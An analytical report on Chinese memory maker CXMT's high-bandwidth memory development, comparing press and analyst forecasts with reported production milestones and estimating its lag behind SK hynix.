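# CXMT's High-Bandwidth Memory Roadmap: Forecast and Reported Dates for HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E

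## What HBM is and what counts as producing it

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory of computers, phones and servers. The chip entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the Hefei city government launched it in 2016, according to Wang, Xie and Patel's *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026). CXMT now ranks fourth in the world, behind Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States, and its share of world DRAM sales is rising fast. The draft prospectus for its Shanghai share listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), put that share at 3.97% for the second quarter of 2025. Wang's *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (2026) reported 7.67% for the fourth quarter, and TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026) gives 9.5% for the second quarter of 2026.

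Almost all of those sales are ordinary memory, but CXMT is also the main Chinese candidate to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM, and since December 2024 US export controls have restricted them from selling China anything equivalent to HBM2E, the third-oldest version, or better. Some foreign HBM still reaches Chinese firms through third countries, according to Wang and colleagues. For Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers of AI processors, a steady legal supply depends largely on when CXMT can make each version and in what quantity.

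CXMT has not published an HBM roadmap with dates. The available dates come from reporters and analysts, who use "produce" to mean different things.

### Why AI processors need it

A language model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training, sit in memory, and the processor has to read them again each time it generates a word or part of a word. Nvidia's H100 processor of 2022 has 80 gigabytes of HBM3 in five stacks and can read about 3 terabytes a second from them. If a model fills that memory and needs all of it at every step, one full reading takes about 27 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 37 words or parts of words a second, however fast the processor calculates. The processor can use each reading to serve many users at once. The same reading would take more than a second and a half from one module of ordinary DDR5 server memory, which supplies roughly 51 gigabytes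 a second.

The difference comes from width. A DDR5 module moves data over 64 pins, while an HBM3 stack has 1,024. Each HBM3 pin carries up to 6.4 gigabits a second, which is no faster than a pin on common DDR5. Multiply pins by speed, divide by the eight bits in a byte, and the stack's bandwidth follows:

1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 = 819 gigabytes per second.

The same sum gives the last column for every generation.

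| Generation | Data pins | Speed per pin (gigabits/s) | Bandwidth per stack (gigabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 |

These speeds are near the top of each generation, and real products vary. SK hynix unveiled its HBM3E at 8 gigabits per pin, or about 1,024 gigabytes a second, a sixth below the figure in the table. The generation names may describe CXMT's products even less precisely, because Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that departs from the standards of JEDEC, the industry body that defines each generation. A Chinese "HBM3" could then differ from a Korean one in speed or in how it connects to the processor.

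### Inside a stack

An HBM stack begins as DRAM chips, called dies, made on a wafer in much the same way as other DRAM. For HBM, the factory also makes holes through each die and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias, or TSVs, later carry signals and power up and down the stack. The factory tests the dies and grinds them thin. Those in SK hynix's first HBM3 were about 30 micrometres thick, less than half the width of a typical human hair.

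Eight or twelve memory dies are then stacked on a base die, which handles traffic between the memory and the processor. The tiny metal bumps between layers are bonded either all at once or layer by layer. With 16-gigabit dies, a stack of eight memory dies ("8-high") holds 16 gigabytes and a stack of twelve ("12-high") holds 24. Finally, a packaging company, which assembles and tests chips, usually mounts the stack and the processor side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with wiring fine enough for more than a thousand connections per stack.

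Units fail at both stages, so HBM has two yields. Front-end yield is the share of dies on the wafer that meet specification. Back-end yield is the share of stacks that still work after bonding and packaging. Output depends on the two multiplied together:

good stacks per wafer = dies per wafer × front-end yield ÷ dies per stack × back-end yield.

In a hypothetical example, a wafer holds 480 dies and half of them pass, leaving 240, enough for thirty 8-high stacks. If 80% of those stacks survive packaging, the wafer yields 24 good stacks, compared with 60 from a perfect process.

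Taller stacks make this worse, because one bad layer can ruin all the good dies in the stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of bonding correctly, about 92% of 8-high stacks and 89% of 12-high stacks would be sound. At 95% per layer, those figures drop to 66% and 54%.

A company that makes good DDR5 still has more problems to solve before it can produce HBM. The HBM die is larger and has to meet stricter requirements, which lowers front-end yield even on a familiar process. Stacking the dies then adds problems that ordinary memory mostly avoids. Wang and colleagues list heat stress, cracked dies, warping and faulty bonds, and report that even the leading suppliers struggle with several of these in 12-high HBM4.

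### From an equipment order to mass production

A company passes six milestones between deciding to make HBM and supplying it regularly. They come roughly in this order, though neighbouring ones can overlap.

1. Equipment orders. The company buys tools for making TSVs, or for bonding and testing stacks. An order is evidence of intent, and perhaps of the capacity the company hopes for. No working stack need exist yet.
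2. Samples. The company gives a customer some units to test. It may have picked them from a much larger number of failures, so samples are no guide to volume or yield.
3. Customer qualification. The customer runs the stacks with its own processor and checks speed, heat and errors over time. It can reject them, and the supplier then revises the design or the process and submits new ones.
4. Risk production. The company starts small runs before the process and the product have fully qualified. The risk is financial: if qualification fails, it may have to scrap what it has made.
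5. Limited production. Customers can buy finished stacks, but few of them, because yield or capacity is low.
6. Mass production. Output for sale is sustained. Press reports rarely attach a volume or a yield to the phrase, so it can cover anything from a few thousand wafers a month to many times that.

An accurate headline about one milestone can mislead readers about later ones. "CXMT delivers HBM3 to customer" is true once a single box of samples has arrived, even if the samples later fail the customer's tests. By September 2026, CXMT had reportedly started risk production of HBM3E at a low rate. "CXMT begins HBM3E production" would be a fair headline for that, but it would not mean that Chinese AI processors were about to ship with CXMT's HBM3E in quantity, which is two milestones later.

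A company can also choose to stop at limited production. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM, with better margins while memory is scarce. Low HBM output alone is therefore weak evidence of what CXMT's engineers can do.

Even SK hynix, the market leader, with long experience of stacking, took eight to eleven months to go from announcing each of its last three HBM generations in this report to announcing their mass production. It announced HBM2E in August 2019 and the start of mass production in July 2020. For HBM3 the two announcements came in October 2021 and June 2022, and for HBM3E in May 2023 and March 2024. Comparing CXMT's first samples with SK hynix's mass production would therefore understate CXMT's lag, probably by most of a year, so the lag is meaningful only when measured at the same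 milestone for the same generation.

### Who supplies the dates

Reuters, Nikkei and The Information have published many of the reports that others repeat, mostly citing unnamed sources. These sources tend to see only one part of the supply chain. An equipment supplier knows about an order and a chip designer knows whether samples have arrived, but neither necessarily knows CXMT's yield. Such reporting is therefore more reliable about past events than about targets a year or two away, since even an accurate leak about a target reveals only what the company hoped for at the time.

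Korean and Taiwanese trade papers are close to the supply chains of CXMT's competitors and often report early on tools, staff and packaging. The Korean papers' readers want to know how long their industry's lead will last. Brokers also publish forecasts, usually to support a view on a company's shares. News summaries often give a date without the reasoning behind it.

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the work of Wang and colleagues, takes its figures from its own model, which it also sells. The inputs include CXMT's filings, factory construction that the firm tracks, and conversations with people in the industry, but some are judgements. For example, the model forecasts that CXMT will move many more wafers to HBM in 2027 and 2028, partly because SemiAnalysis assumes that the Chinese government will press for it. That assumption is reasonable, but the capacity figures for those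 years depend on it.

Citing TrendForce takes more care because it publishes two kinds of material. Analysts at the Taiwanese research firm produce their own estimates of prices, output and market share. TrendForce News mostly summarises other outlets and, according to a note on its pages, operates independently from the research team. Its article of 8 September 2026 on CXMT contains both. The 9.5% market share is TrendForce's own figure. Remarks by CXMT's general manager came from the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, a claim about HBM research money from Phoenix News, and an estimate of Apple's memory needs from the technology site Wccftech. Citing all of this as "according to TrendForce" would suggest that the firm's analysts stand behind claims they may never have examined.

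Relayed reports also make it look as if there is more evidence than there is. Five articles that repeat one story from unnamed sources provide no more evidence than one article would, and a forecast is no more reliable because it appears in several languages.

### What CXMT has disclosed

CXMT has been far vaguer about HBM than about its other products. When it declared mass production of LPDDR6, the latest low-power memory for phones, in September 2026, it gave the peak speed, die capacity, package type and first phone to use it. On HBM, general manager Zhao Lun said only that CXMT would keep advancing its products and processes "in line with its technology roadmap and business plans", according to TrendForce's report of an investor briefing on 7 September 2026. He named no generation or date, though his wording suggests that CXMT has an internal roadmap.

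CXMT has to describe its business in its prospectus because it is raising money from the public. According to Wang and colleagues, the prospectus does not mention HBM and discloses no dedicated HBM project. The December 2025 draft fits that description in the places where HBM would most naturally appear. Its glossary defines the ordinary families of DRAM (DDR, LPDDR and GDDR) and some niche module formats, but not HBM. Its list of DRAM types on the market ends with "other new high-end memory" (其他新型高端存储器), which could include HBM. The draft also compares CXMT's server memory with that of Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and Taiwan's Nanya as of 30 June 2025, and marks each product as in mass production or in development. That comparison covers only DDR4 and DDR5, so it omits HBM, the server product in which the Korean companies' lead matters most.

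CXMT appears to have earned very little from HBM in the first half of 2025, when DDR and LPDDR brought in 97.6% of its main business revenue. "Other products and services" made up the remaining 2.4%, or about 371 million yuan, so HBM sales cannot have been higher than that unless the company booked HBM under DDR. Wang and colleagues estimate that HBM production was also small, at about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025.

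The prospectus's silence about future products is harder to interpret. US export controls directly target HBM, and the US government had been considering sanctions on CXMT since at least March 2024, so the company had good reason to leave HBM out of a public filing even if the work was going well. The prospectus is good evidence that CXMT's HBM business was tiny in early 2025, but little can be inferred from it about what the company's laboratories had achieved.

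CXMT planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan from its listing on three projects: 7.5 billion on upgrading production lines, 13 billion on upgrading its DRAM technology and 9 billion on "forward-looking" DRAM research. Phoenix News, as relayed by TrendForce, described HBM and its packaging as key priorities of the 9 billion, which seems at first to contradict SemiAnalysis. In the December draft's chapter on the use of the proceeds, CXMT describes the research in general terms, as work on new technology across design, processes, packaging and modules, and does not name HBM. The two accounts can both be right, since research that broad could include HBM. But the claim that HBM is a priority comes from Phoenix News, and CXMT does not commit in that chapter to spending a specific sum on HBM or having a product ready by a specific year.

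The 9 billion yuan does not limit what CXMT could spend either. CXMT priced its shares at 8.66 yuan and expected the listing to raise about 57.9 billion yuan before costs, excluding any extra shares sold to meet demand, according to the official share notice that China Securities Journal (2026) carried on 15 July 2026. After costs, that was some 28 billion yuan more than the 29.5 billion it planned to spend on the three projects.

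## HBM2 and HBM2E forecasts and what happened

In February 2024 the press reported that CXMT was buying equipment for HBM, and by August that it was mass-producing HBM2. The August claim was probably wrong. In December CXMT was reportedly still at the customer-sample stage, and by September 2025 it had shipped little HBM of any kind.

### From equipment orders to samples

In one of the earliest forecasts, from August 2023, industry sources told the South China Morning Post that CXMT was China's best hope for HBM but might need up to four years to bring it to market (Pan, *Tech war*). That allowed for a launch as late as August 2027. The sources didn't specify a generation and were unsure whether CXMT would go ahead at all, so their estimate reflected how difficult the work looked to outsiders.

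By February 2024 CXMT had ordered and received some tools for making and testing HBM from US and Japanese suppliers, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT aims to build country's first advanced memory chips for AI*, and had made DRAM stacking a priority since 2023. A chip industry executive told Nikkei that CXMT was keen to get the equipment, which export controls did not then cover, even though its HBM technology "isn't yet ready for mass production". The order was a weaker sign of timing than most, because the threat of new controls gave CXMT a reason to buy early regardless of how ready its technology was.

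Nikkei gave no production date. The technology site Tom's Hardware estimated one in *China's CXMT reportedly aims to make HBM memory for AI chips*, its article on the Nikkei story. It expected CXMT not to release HBM products "for another year or two", until roughly February 2025 to February 2026, because the company was still buying equipment. It also expected CXMT to start with HBM3 or HBM3E, so the estimate was for a more advanced product than the one CXMT turned out to be working on.

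The first report of samples came in May 2024, in Potkin and Baptista's *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets*. Three people briefed on the matter told Reuters that CXMT had developed sample HBM chips with the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics, and two of them said that clients were already looking at the samples. Other sources said that Chinese efforts were concentrating on HBM2.

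Potkin and Baptista also had evidence that did not depend on unnamed sources. CXMT had filed almost 130 patents related to HBM in the United States, China and Taiwan, of which 14 were published in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 69 in the first months of 2024. These patents make it very likely that CXMT had a serious research programme well before the press noticed it, though they don't prove that the company could manufacture HBM.

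### The report of mass production

On 2 August 2024 the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES published a story headlined "CXMT begins mass producing HBM2". The story's summary in DIGITIMES's *News tagged HBM* was more cautious: China was "attempting to produce" HBM, according to South Korean industry insiders. Three days later, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (Wu, 2024) summarised the same story. The story's headline there still said that CXMT was mass-producing HBM2, but according to the text below it, CXMT was building its HBM production lines. It had brought in some equipment and might order more in the second half of the year. A second story in the roundup reported that the lines were under construction in Beijing and Hefei and were intended to make 8-high HBM2.

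The headline and the text could both be true, because a company can run one line while it builds others. But neither summary includes a customer, a yield or any quantity of finished stacks. Together, they are better evidence that CXMT was preparing to make HBM2 than that it was already selling it.

Tom's Hardware repeated the claim, and on 6 August TrendForce's *ChangXin Memory Technologies in China Has Reportedly Begun Mass Production of HBM2* (2024) relayed the Tom's Hardware version, adding "if confirmed" and a warning that the yield was uncertain. A day later, the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily published *China Accelerates HBM2 Mass Production*, which cited DIGITIMES directly. It also called yield and volume uncertain, and added that CXMT was considering a line in Hefei for 50,000 HBM wafers a month, ten times what SemiAnalysis believes CXMT was devoting to HBM at the end of 2025.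 The newspaper interviewed Kim Yang-peng of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, who expected CXMT's yield to be inferior but admitted not knowing how China had built the capability.

These articles all seem to rely on the same DIGITIMES story, which cited unnamed Korean insiders. *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, published by the analyst Ray Wang in April 2025, first attributes the claim to "reports" but later states as fact that CXMT's HBM2 entered mass production in 2024.

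### The claim that CXMT was two years ahead

TrendForce wrote that mass production in August 2024 would put CXMT about two years ahead of the expected timeline. Asia Business Daily said it had initially been expected in 2026. CXMT had announced no such date, and none of the earlier reports had given one for its HBM2.

The 2026 date almost certainly comes from the Reuters report of May 2024, in which Potkin and Baptista wrote that Huawei was aiming to produce HBM2 with other Chinese companies by 2026. They attributed this to two people and introduced it with the word "separately", several paragraphs after mentioning CXMT's samples. They then cited a report in The Information that the Huawei-led group included Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory maker, but they did not name CXMT as a member.

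The day after the Reuters story, TrendForce's *Progress Made in Chinese Consortium's Development of HBM* (2024) gave the 2026 target in its headline and mentioned CXMT before any other company. The text distinguished Huawei's plan from CXMT's samples, but someone reading only the headline and opening paragraphs could have mistaken 2026 for CXMT's own deadline.

In its August article, TrendForce attributed to Nikkei an estimate that CXMT would need one to two years to reach mass production. The Nikkei text that the news site KrASIA republished in full has no such estimate. The estimate matches the "year or two" that Tom's Hardware inferred from the equipment purchases, so TrendForce seems to have misattributed that outlet's guess to Nikkei.

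The dates also don't support the claim that CXMT was about two years early. One to two years from February 2024 is February 2025 to February 2026, so mass production in August 2024 would have been six to eighteen months early. CXMT would have been about two years early only against the 2026 target. The claim therefore compared a doubtful CXMT milestone with a different group of companies' deadline, and it is not evidence that CXMT was ahead of its own plan.

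### Still sampling in December

At the end of 2024, the bank Citigroup described much less progress. Customers were sampling CXMT's HBM2, and low-volume production would probably begin in mid-2025, according to *CXMT Achieves 80% Yield for DDR5 Chips*, AleksandarK's summary of the bank's analysis for the technology site TechPowerUp. TrendForce's *Chinese DRAM Giant CXMT Reportedly Achieves 80% DDR5 Yield* (2024) relayed the same forecast on 30 December and added, citing the Chinese site MyDrivers, that CXMT had started buying HBM2 production equipment, including machines for TSVs, in the third quarter of 2024.

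That detail conflicts with Nikkei, which reported HBM equipment arriving by February. MyDrivers may have meant the further orders that DIGITIMES expected in the second half of the year. Either way, CXMT was still buying basic HBM2 tools in the same quarter it had supposedly begun mass production.

The August and December reports are compatible only if "mass production" in August meant something like trial runs. Sampling is consistent with mass production, since a supplier at that stage still sends samples to new customers and may send revised ones to old customers. But it would be odd for a company to mass-produce HBM2 in August and then need until the following summer to start low-volume production.

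Citigroup's December account is more believable than the August headline. It fits the samples that Reuters reported in May and leaves about a year for customers to test them and for CXMT to improve its process, while the August headline leaves less than three months. Even SK hynix, which had been making HBM for years, took about eight months to go from developing HBM3 to mass-producing it. However, the summaries do not include how the bank knew about the samples, and its mid-2025 date was only a forecast.

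Later evidence also counts against mass production in 2024. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., September 2025) reported that CXMT had "not shipped much HBM" and had not yet built out the tools needed to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. If CXMT had been mass-producing HBM2 since August 2024, it would by then have had a year of output to sell in China, where an HBM shortage was limiting Huawei's production of AI processors.

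CXMT's sales are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues found that DDR and LPDDR brought in roughly 99% of its 2025 revenue of about $8.6 billion, which leaves about $86 million for everything else, including HBM. CXMT could still have made small deliveries. Citigroup's forecast of low-volume production in mid-2025 may well have been accurate, but no report has confirmed when that production began. Wang and colleagues assign 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, which would fit the forecast, but they do not say how many were for HBM2.

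### The search for a product

No teardown showing CXMT's HBM2 has come to light, nor has a named customer or a commercial product that uses it. Huawei is the obvious candidate for a customer. MyDrivers, as relayed by TrendForce, wrote that Huawei's Ascend 910 series relied on CXMT's HBM. TweakTown's *Chinese company announces trial production of HBM2* suggested only that memory from Tongfu's trial runs could end up in Huawei's processors.

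Physical evidence suggests that the memory in Huawei's Ascend 910C came from Korean companies rather than CXMT. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of the processor and found components from Samsung and SK hynix. GMX's *Huawei 'powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung'*, which covers the same teardown, identifies the memory as HBM2E from both companies. A few samples cannot represent every processor in the Ascend 910 series, some of which use HBM2. But Huawei had little reason to put CXMT's HBM2 in the 910C while it still had HBM2E, because the change would have cut the processor's memory bandwidth by a third.

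CXMT's ordinary memory has been much easier to find. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* identifies its newest DDR5 in a Gloway memory module. Anyone can buy that module, whereas Chinese AI processors go mostly to large companies, so a small batch of HBM2 could have escaped notice. Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether one did. According to TrendForce, Huawei has announced two types of HBM under its own names for its newer Ascend 950 series without disclosing who makes them.

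### Why CXMT passed over HBM2E

HBM2E would have been the natural next step after HBM2, but the reports and analyses that give dates for CXMT's HBM2 or HBM3 give none for HBM2E. A broker may have published a forecast that the press didn't report, but there is no well-known date to compare with what happened.

In April 2025, Ray Wang explained the omission by noting that most Chinese AI processors already had HBM2E, so few sales would be left by the time CXMT could mass-produce its own. Huawei's Ascend 910B had four stacks and its 910C had eight, mostly from Samsung, and the BR100 from the Chinese designer Biren had four. Nvidia had sold more than a million H20 processors with the newer HBM3 in China. Chinese designers had to compete with those, which gave CXMT a reason to aim for HBM3.

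The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Every unit of a processor designed for HBM2E needs new stacks, and the US controls of December 2024 had just cut off the legal supply, which should have made Chinese HBM2E more valuable. A stockpile of foreign HBM reduced the need for it, at least for a while. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung alone had shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. But Patel and colleagues also expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, and Huawei would probably have wanted a Chinese HBM2E then.

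The manufacturing case for skipping a generation is stronger. Wang judged that CXMT's existing DRAM processes were increasingly capable of making the dies for both HBM2E and HBM3. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, likewise thought CXMT's most advanced process at the time was good enough for generations up to HBM3. If the same process could make dies for either product, stopping at HBM2E would have saved CXMT little work on die manufacturing and left it with a product customers would soon want to replace.

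CXMT has not given its own reasons. Reuters reported in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) that the company was preparing in October 2026 to start producing HBM3E despite yields as low as 20%. No report of a CXMT HBM2E product had appeared in the meantime.

| Date of claim | Source | Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Pan | CXMT may need up to four years to bring HBM to market | Samples existed by May 2024; the four years end in August 2027 |
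| February 2024 | Nikkei Asia | CXMT has HBM equipment, but its technology is not ready for mass production | Fits all the later evidence |
| May 2024 | Potkin and Baptista | Clients are looking at samples made with Tongfu | Citigroup also reported customer sampling in December |
| August 2024 | DIGITIMES | CXMT has begun mass-producing HBM2 | Probably wrong: sampling continued in December, and CXMT had shipped little HBM by September 2025 |
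| August 2024 | TrendForce; Asia Business Daily | CXMT is about two years ahead of schedule | Unsupported: the 2026 target belonged to a Huawei-led group |
| December 2024 | AleksandarK, citing Citigroup | Low-volume HBM2 production will begin in mid-2025 | Plausible, but no confirmed start date, customer or product |
| April 2025 | Wang | CXMT is not pursuing HBM2E | No CXMT HBM2E product has appeared |

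## HBM3 and HBM3E forecasts and the lag behind SK hynix

Most forecasts made in 2025 put CXMT's mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and of HBM3E in 2027, but HBM3E seems to have come first. Morgan Stanley believes that CXMT began mass-producing HBM3E in November 2026, while no report has confirmed that it has started mass-producing HBM3. If the bank is right, CXMT began mass-producing HBM3E two years and eight months after SK hynix. The performance gap looks wider, because CXMT's HBM3E reportedly performs more like the HBM3 that SK hynix was already mass-producing in June 2022.

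### HBM3 was due in 2026

In April 2025, Ray Wang expected CXMT to start mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026. Wang based the forecast on CXMT's progress with ordinary DRAM and on reports that it was already working on HBM3. Wang knew the forecast was bold and thought even a launch in late 2026 would surprise many people.

CXMT had reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners by October and was aiming for mass production in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. In January 2026 the Korean business paper Chosun Biz also reported a plan for mass production that year. Tom's Hardware relayed the Chosun Biz story in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, with "by the end of 2026" in the headline but its own estimate of 2026 or 2027 in the article.

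The apparent delay from the first half of the year to the end of it is poor evidence that CXMT's own schedule had moved. Only Wang had named a half-year, and the plan reported in January to start "this year" could have meant either half.

Better evidence came in June 2026, when Ray Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of 8-high HBM3. CXMT must have been making some stacks by then, so limited production may have begun on time. Sustained output clearly had not begun, and the first-half date was missed. Three weeks remain in the period covered by the forecasts for 2026 as a whole, and there is no sign that sustained output has started.

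Delivering samples to Huawei did not guarantee an order. Tom's Hardware found the delivery surprising because Huawei had designed its Ascend 950 processors around its own types of HBM.

### Skipping to HBM3E

Wang and colleagues also saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3 and focus on 8-high and 12-high HBM3E. CXMT's customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027, when mainstream AI processors would be using HBM3E, HBM4 or HBM4E. An HBM3 product that became reliable only in late 2026 would have been out of date almost immediately.

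According to the people who spoke to Reuters in October 2026, CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, at least nine months before the reported HBM3 deliveries to Huawei. Analysts at the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2025 had told Wang that Chinese HBM companies were mainly targeting HBM3E. Forecasters who assumed that CXMT would finish one generation before starting the next would have dated HBM3E too late.

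The production reports since August 2026 have all been about HBM3E, but CXMT has not said that it is skipping HBM3 and may still sell some.

### Forecasts for HBM3E

The earliest HBM3E forecast was also the least accurate. According to Wang, SemiAnalysis projected in January 2024 that CXMT's HBM3E "could begin shipping by mid-2025". If the January date is right, SemiAnalysis made the projection a month before Nikkei reported that CXMT had received its first HBM tools. Wang doubted the projection and considered HBM3E unlikely even in 2026.

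The brokerage Hyundai Motor Securities expected CXMT to push for mass production in 2027, according to Wang. Liang and Li gave the same year in their June 2025 DIGITIMES article, *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap*. Three months later, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that CXMT would likely be able to produce HBM3E in 2026.

The forecast became a stronger claim as other outlets repeated it. The Korean outlet Business Post reported it, and DIGITIMES then covered the Business Post story under a headline that described CXMT as "said to target" mass production in 2026 (Chen, in *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production*). Patel and colleagues had written that CXMT would probably be able to produce HBM3E, which is a lower bar than mass production and doesn't imply that CXMT had set a target.

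In October DIGITIMES again gave 2027, this time as the year in which CXMT would finish developing HBM3E. The newspaper had published 2027, 2026 and 2027 within five months because it was relaying different sources about different milestones.

### Has production begun?

At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing it with their processors and could use it in products in 2027, when CXMT planned to expand production, according to the Korean business site The Investor. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* described the August output as risk production, which fits The Information's report, since customers were still testing the memory.

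On 28 October Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of Reuters' two sources expected limited production to begin within two months.

On 5 December, the Chinese technology site 快科技 (MyDrivers) cited a new Morgan Stanley research note in reporting that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM3E in November (*国产HBM3e内存终于量产了*, 2026). Two days later the story appeared in Taiwan and South Korea. 林 (2026), in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*, directly quotes the bank's statement that its checks showed CXMT had entered HBM3E mass production in November. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, cites 快科技 and compares the claim with the Reuters forecast.

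All three articles rely on the same bank, so they count as one piece of evidence, though a fairly good one. "Checks" in a broker's note usually means conversations with suppliers and customers, and November falls within the window Reuters had given. Production of some kind very probably began.

It is much less certain that the November start was mass production. Reuters' source had expected a limited start, and the coverage of the note gives no output figure for November. Mass production would also have come quickly, since CXMT's customers were still testing in late August 2026. SK hynix reached mass production of HBM3E seven months after announcing in August 2023 that it was supplying samples. CXMT could have moved faster because Chinese chip designers badly need memory and may accept stacks that Nvidia would reject. But "limited production" describes the November start better until someone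 reports volumes or a processor on sale with CXMT's HBM3E.

### Which forecasts held

Most of the verdicts below change with the milestone. "Small runs" means any output beyond laboratory work, including risk production.

| Date | Forecast | Judged by small runs | Judged by mass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | SemiAnalysis, quoted by Wang: HBM3E ships by mid-2025 | Slipped by about 14 months | Slipped by at least 16 months |
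| April 2025 | Wang: HBM3 mass production in the first half of 2026 | Possibly held | Slipped |
| April 2025 | Hyundai Motor Securities, quoted by Wang: HBM3E mass production in 2027 | Came early | Early if Morgan Stanley is right, otherwise open |
| June 2025 | Liang and Li: HBM3E launch in 2027 | Came early | Early if Morgan Stanley is right, otherwise open |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues: CXMT able to produce HBM3E in 2026 | Held | Held if Morgan Stanley is right |
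| October 2025 | DIGITIMES: HBM3 mass production in 2026 | Possibly held | No confirmed start by early December |
| January 2026 | Tom's Hardware, citing Chosun Biz: HBM3 mass production in 2026 | Possibly held | No confirmed start by early December |
| October 2026 | Reuters: limited HBM3E production by late December | Held | Not forecast |

The forecast by Patel and colleagues has been the most accurate, partly because they worded it cautiously. Wang expected HBM3 in early 2026 and doubted that HBM3E would arrive that year. Wang got the order wrong but was close on CXMT's general pace.

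### Estimates of the lag

Since May 2024, published estimates of how far CXMT trails have fallen from a decade to about two years. The ten-year estimate came from Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital, whom Potkin and Baptista quoted in their Reuters report on CXMT's first samples. Chiou was talking about Chinese chipmakers in general.

| Date | Estimated lag | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
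| May 2024 | A decade | Chiou, in Potkin and Baptista | General judgement on Chinese HBM |
| December 2024 | Six to eight years | Wang, in earlier work | Comparison of four companies' HBM roadmaps |
| April 2025 | About four years, or three | Wang | HBM3 in 2026, or HBM3E in 2027 |
| September 2025 | Two years | Chen | HBM3E in 2026 |
| October 2025 | Three to four years | DIGITIMES | HBM3E development finished in 2027 |
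| August 2026 | Three to five years | The Information, relayed by The Investor | People familiar with CXMT |
| December 2026 | About two years | 快科技 | HBM3E production in November |

Much of the fall in the estimated lag comes from a change in what people were comparing. In December 2024, CXMT's most advanced known HBM was HBM2. By April 2025, Wang was using products that CXMT planned to make, and whether the lag was four years or three depended only on which of two plans was used. Chen's two-year estimate in September also assumed that a forecast would come true. Estimates based on plans will usually be lower than those based on existing products, because plans rarely allow for delays.

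The August 2026 figure for the lag behind SK hynix is higher than several earlier ones, even though CXMT had just started making HBM3E. People close to the company may have been thinking of yields and reliability, where CXMT is further behind than its launch dates suggest.

### Working out the lag

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

lag = date CXMT reached a milestone − date SK hynix reached the same milestone.

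Except for HBM2, SK hynix's dates are easy to find because the company announces them. It listed its first HBM2 stacks for sale in the third quarter of 2016, which is closer to limited production than to mass production. CXMT's dates come from the reports above and, for HBM2, from Citigroup's forecast.

| Generation and milestone | SK hynix | CXMT | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, limited production | Third quarter of 2016 | Mid-2025, unconfirmed | Almost 9 years |
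| HBM3, first announcement or samples | October 2021 | October 2025 | 4 years |
| HBM3, mass production | June 2022 | Not confirmed by early December 2026 | About 4½ years and growing |
| HBM3E, samples | August 2023 | August 2026 | 3 years |
| HBM3E, mass production | March 2024 | November 2026, per Morgan Stanley | 2 years 8 months |

If November was only limited production and mass production comes with the expansion planned for 2027, the last figure rises to between two years ten months and three years nine months. 快科技's "about two years" is too low even on Morgan Stanley's date. The Investor also estimates roughly two years, but it compares SK hynix's mass production with CXMT's small runs, which understates the lag. Even those dates, March 2024 and August 2026, are nearly two and a half years apart.

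The sample dates are the best evidence that CXMT is catching up, because they mark similar milestones at both companies and do not depend on the definition of mass production. CXMT went from HBM3 samples to HBM3E samples in about ten months. SK hynix took 22 months from announcing HBM3 to sampling HBM3E, so the lag fell by about a year. However, the CXMT dates are when the press reported the samples, and either set could have shipped some months earlier.

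### Why skipping a generation shrinks the figure

By starting mass production of HBM3E in November 2026, CXMT is two years and eight months behind SK hynix. If it had started with HBM3 that month instead, it would have been four years and five months behind. The 21-month difference comes entirely from the choice of product and equals the time between SK hynix's own HBM3 and HBM3E launches.

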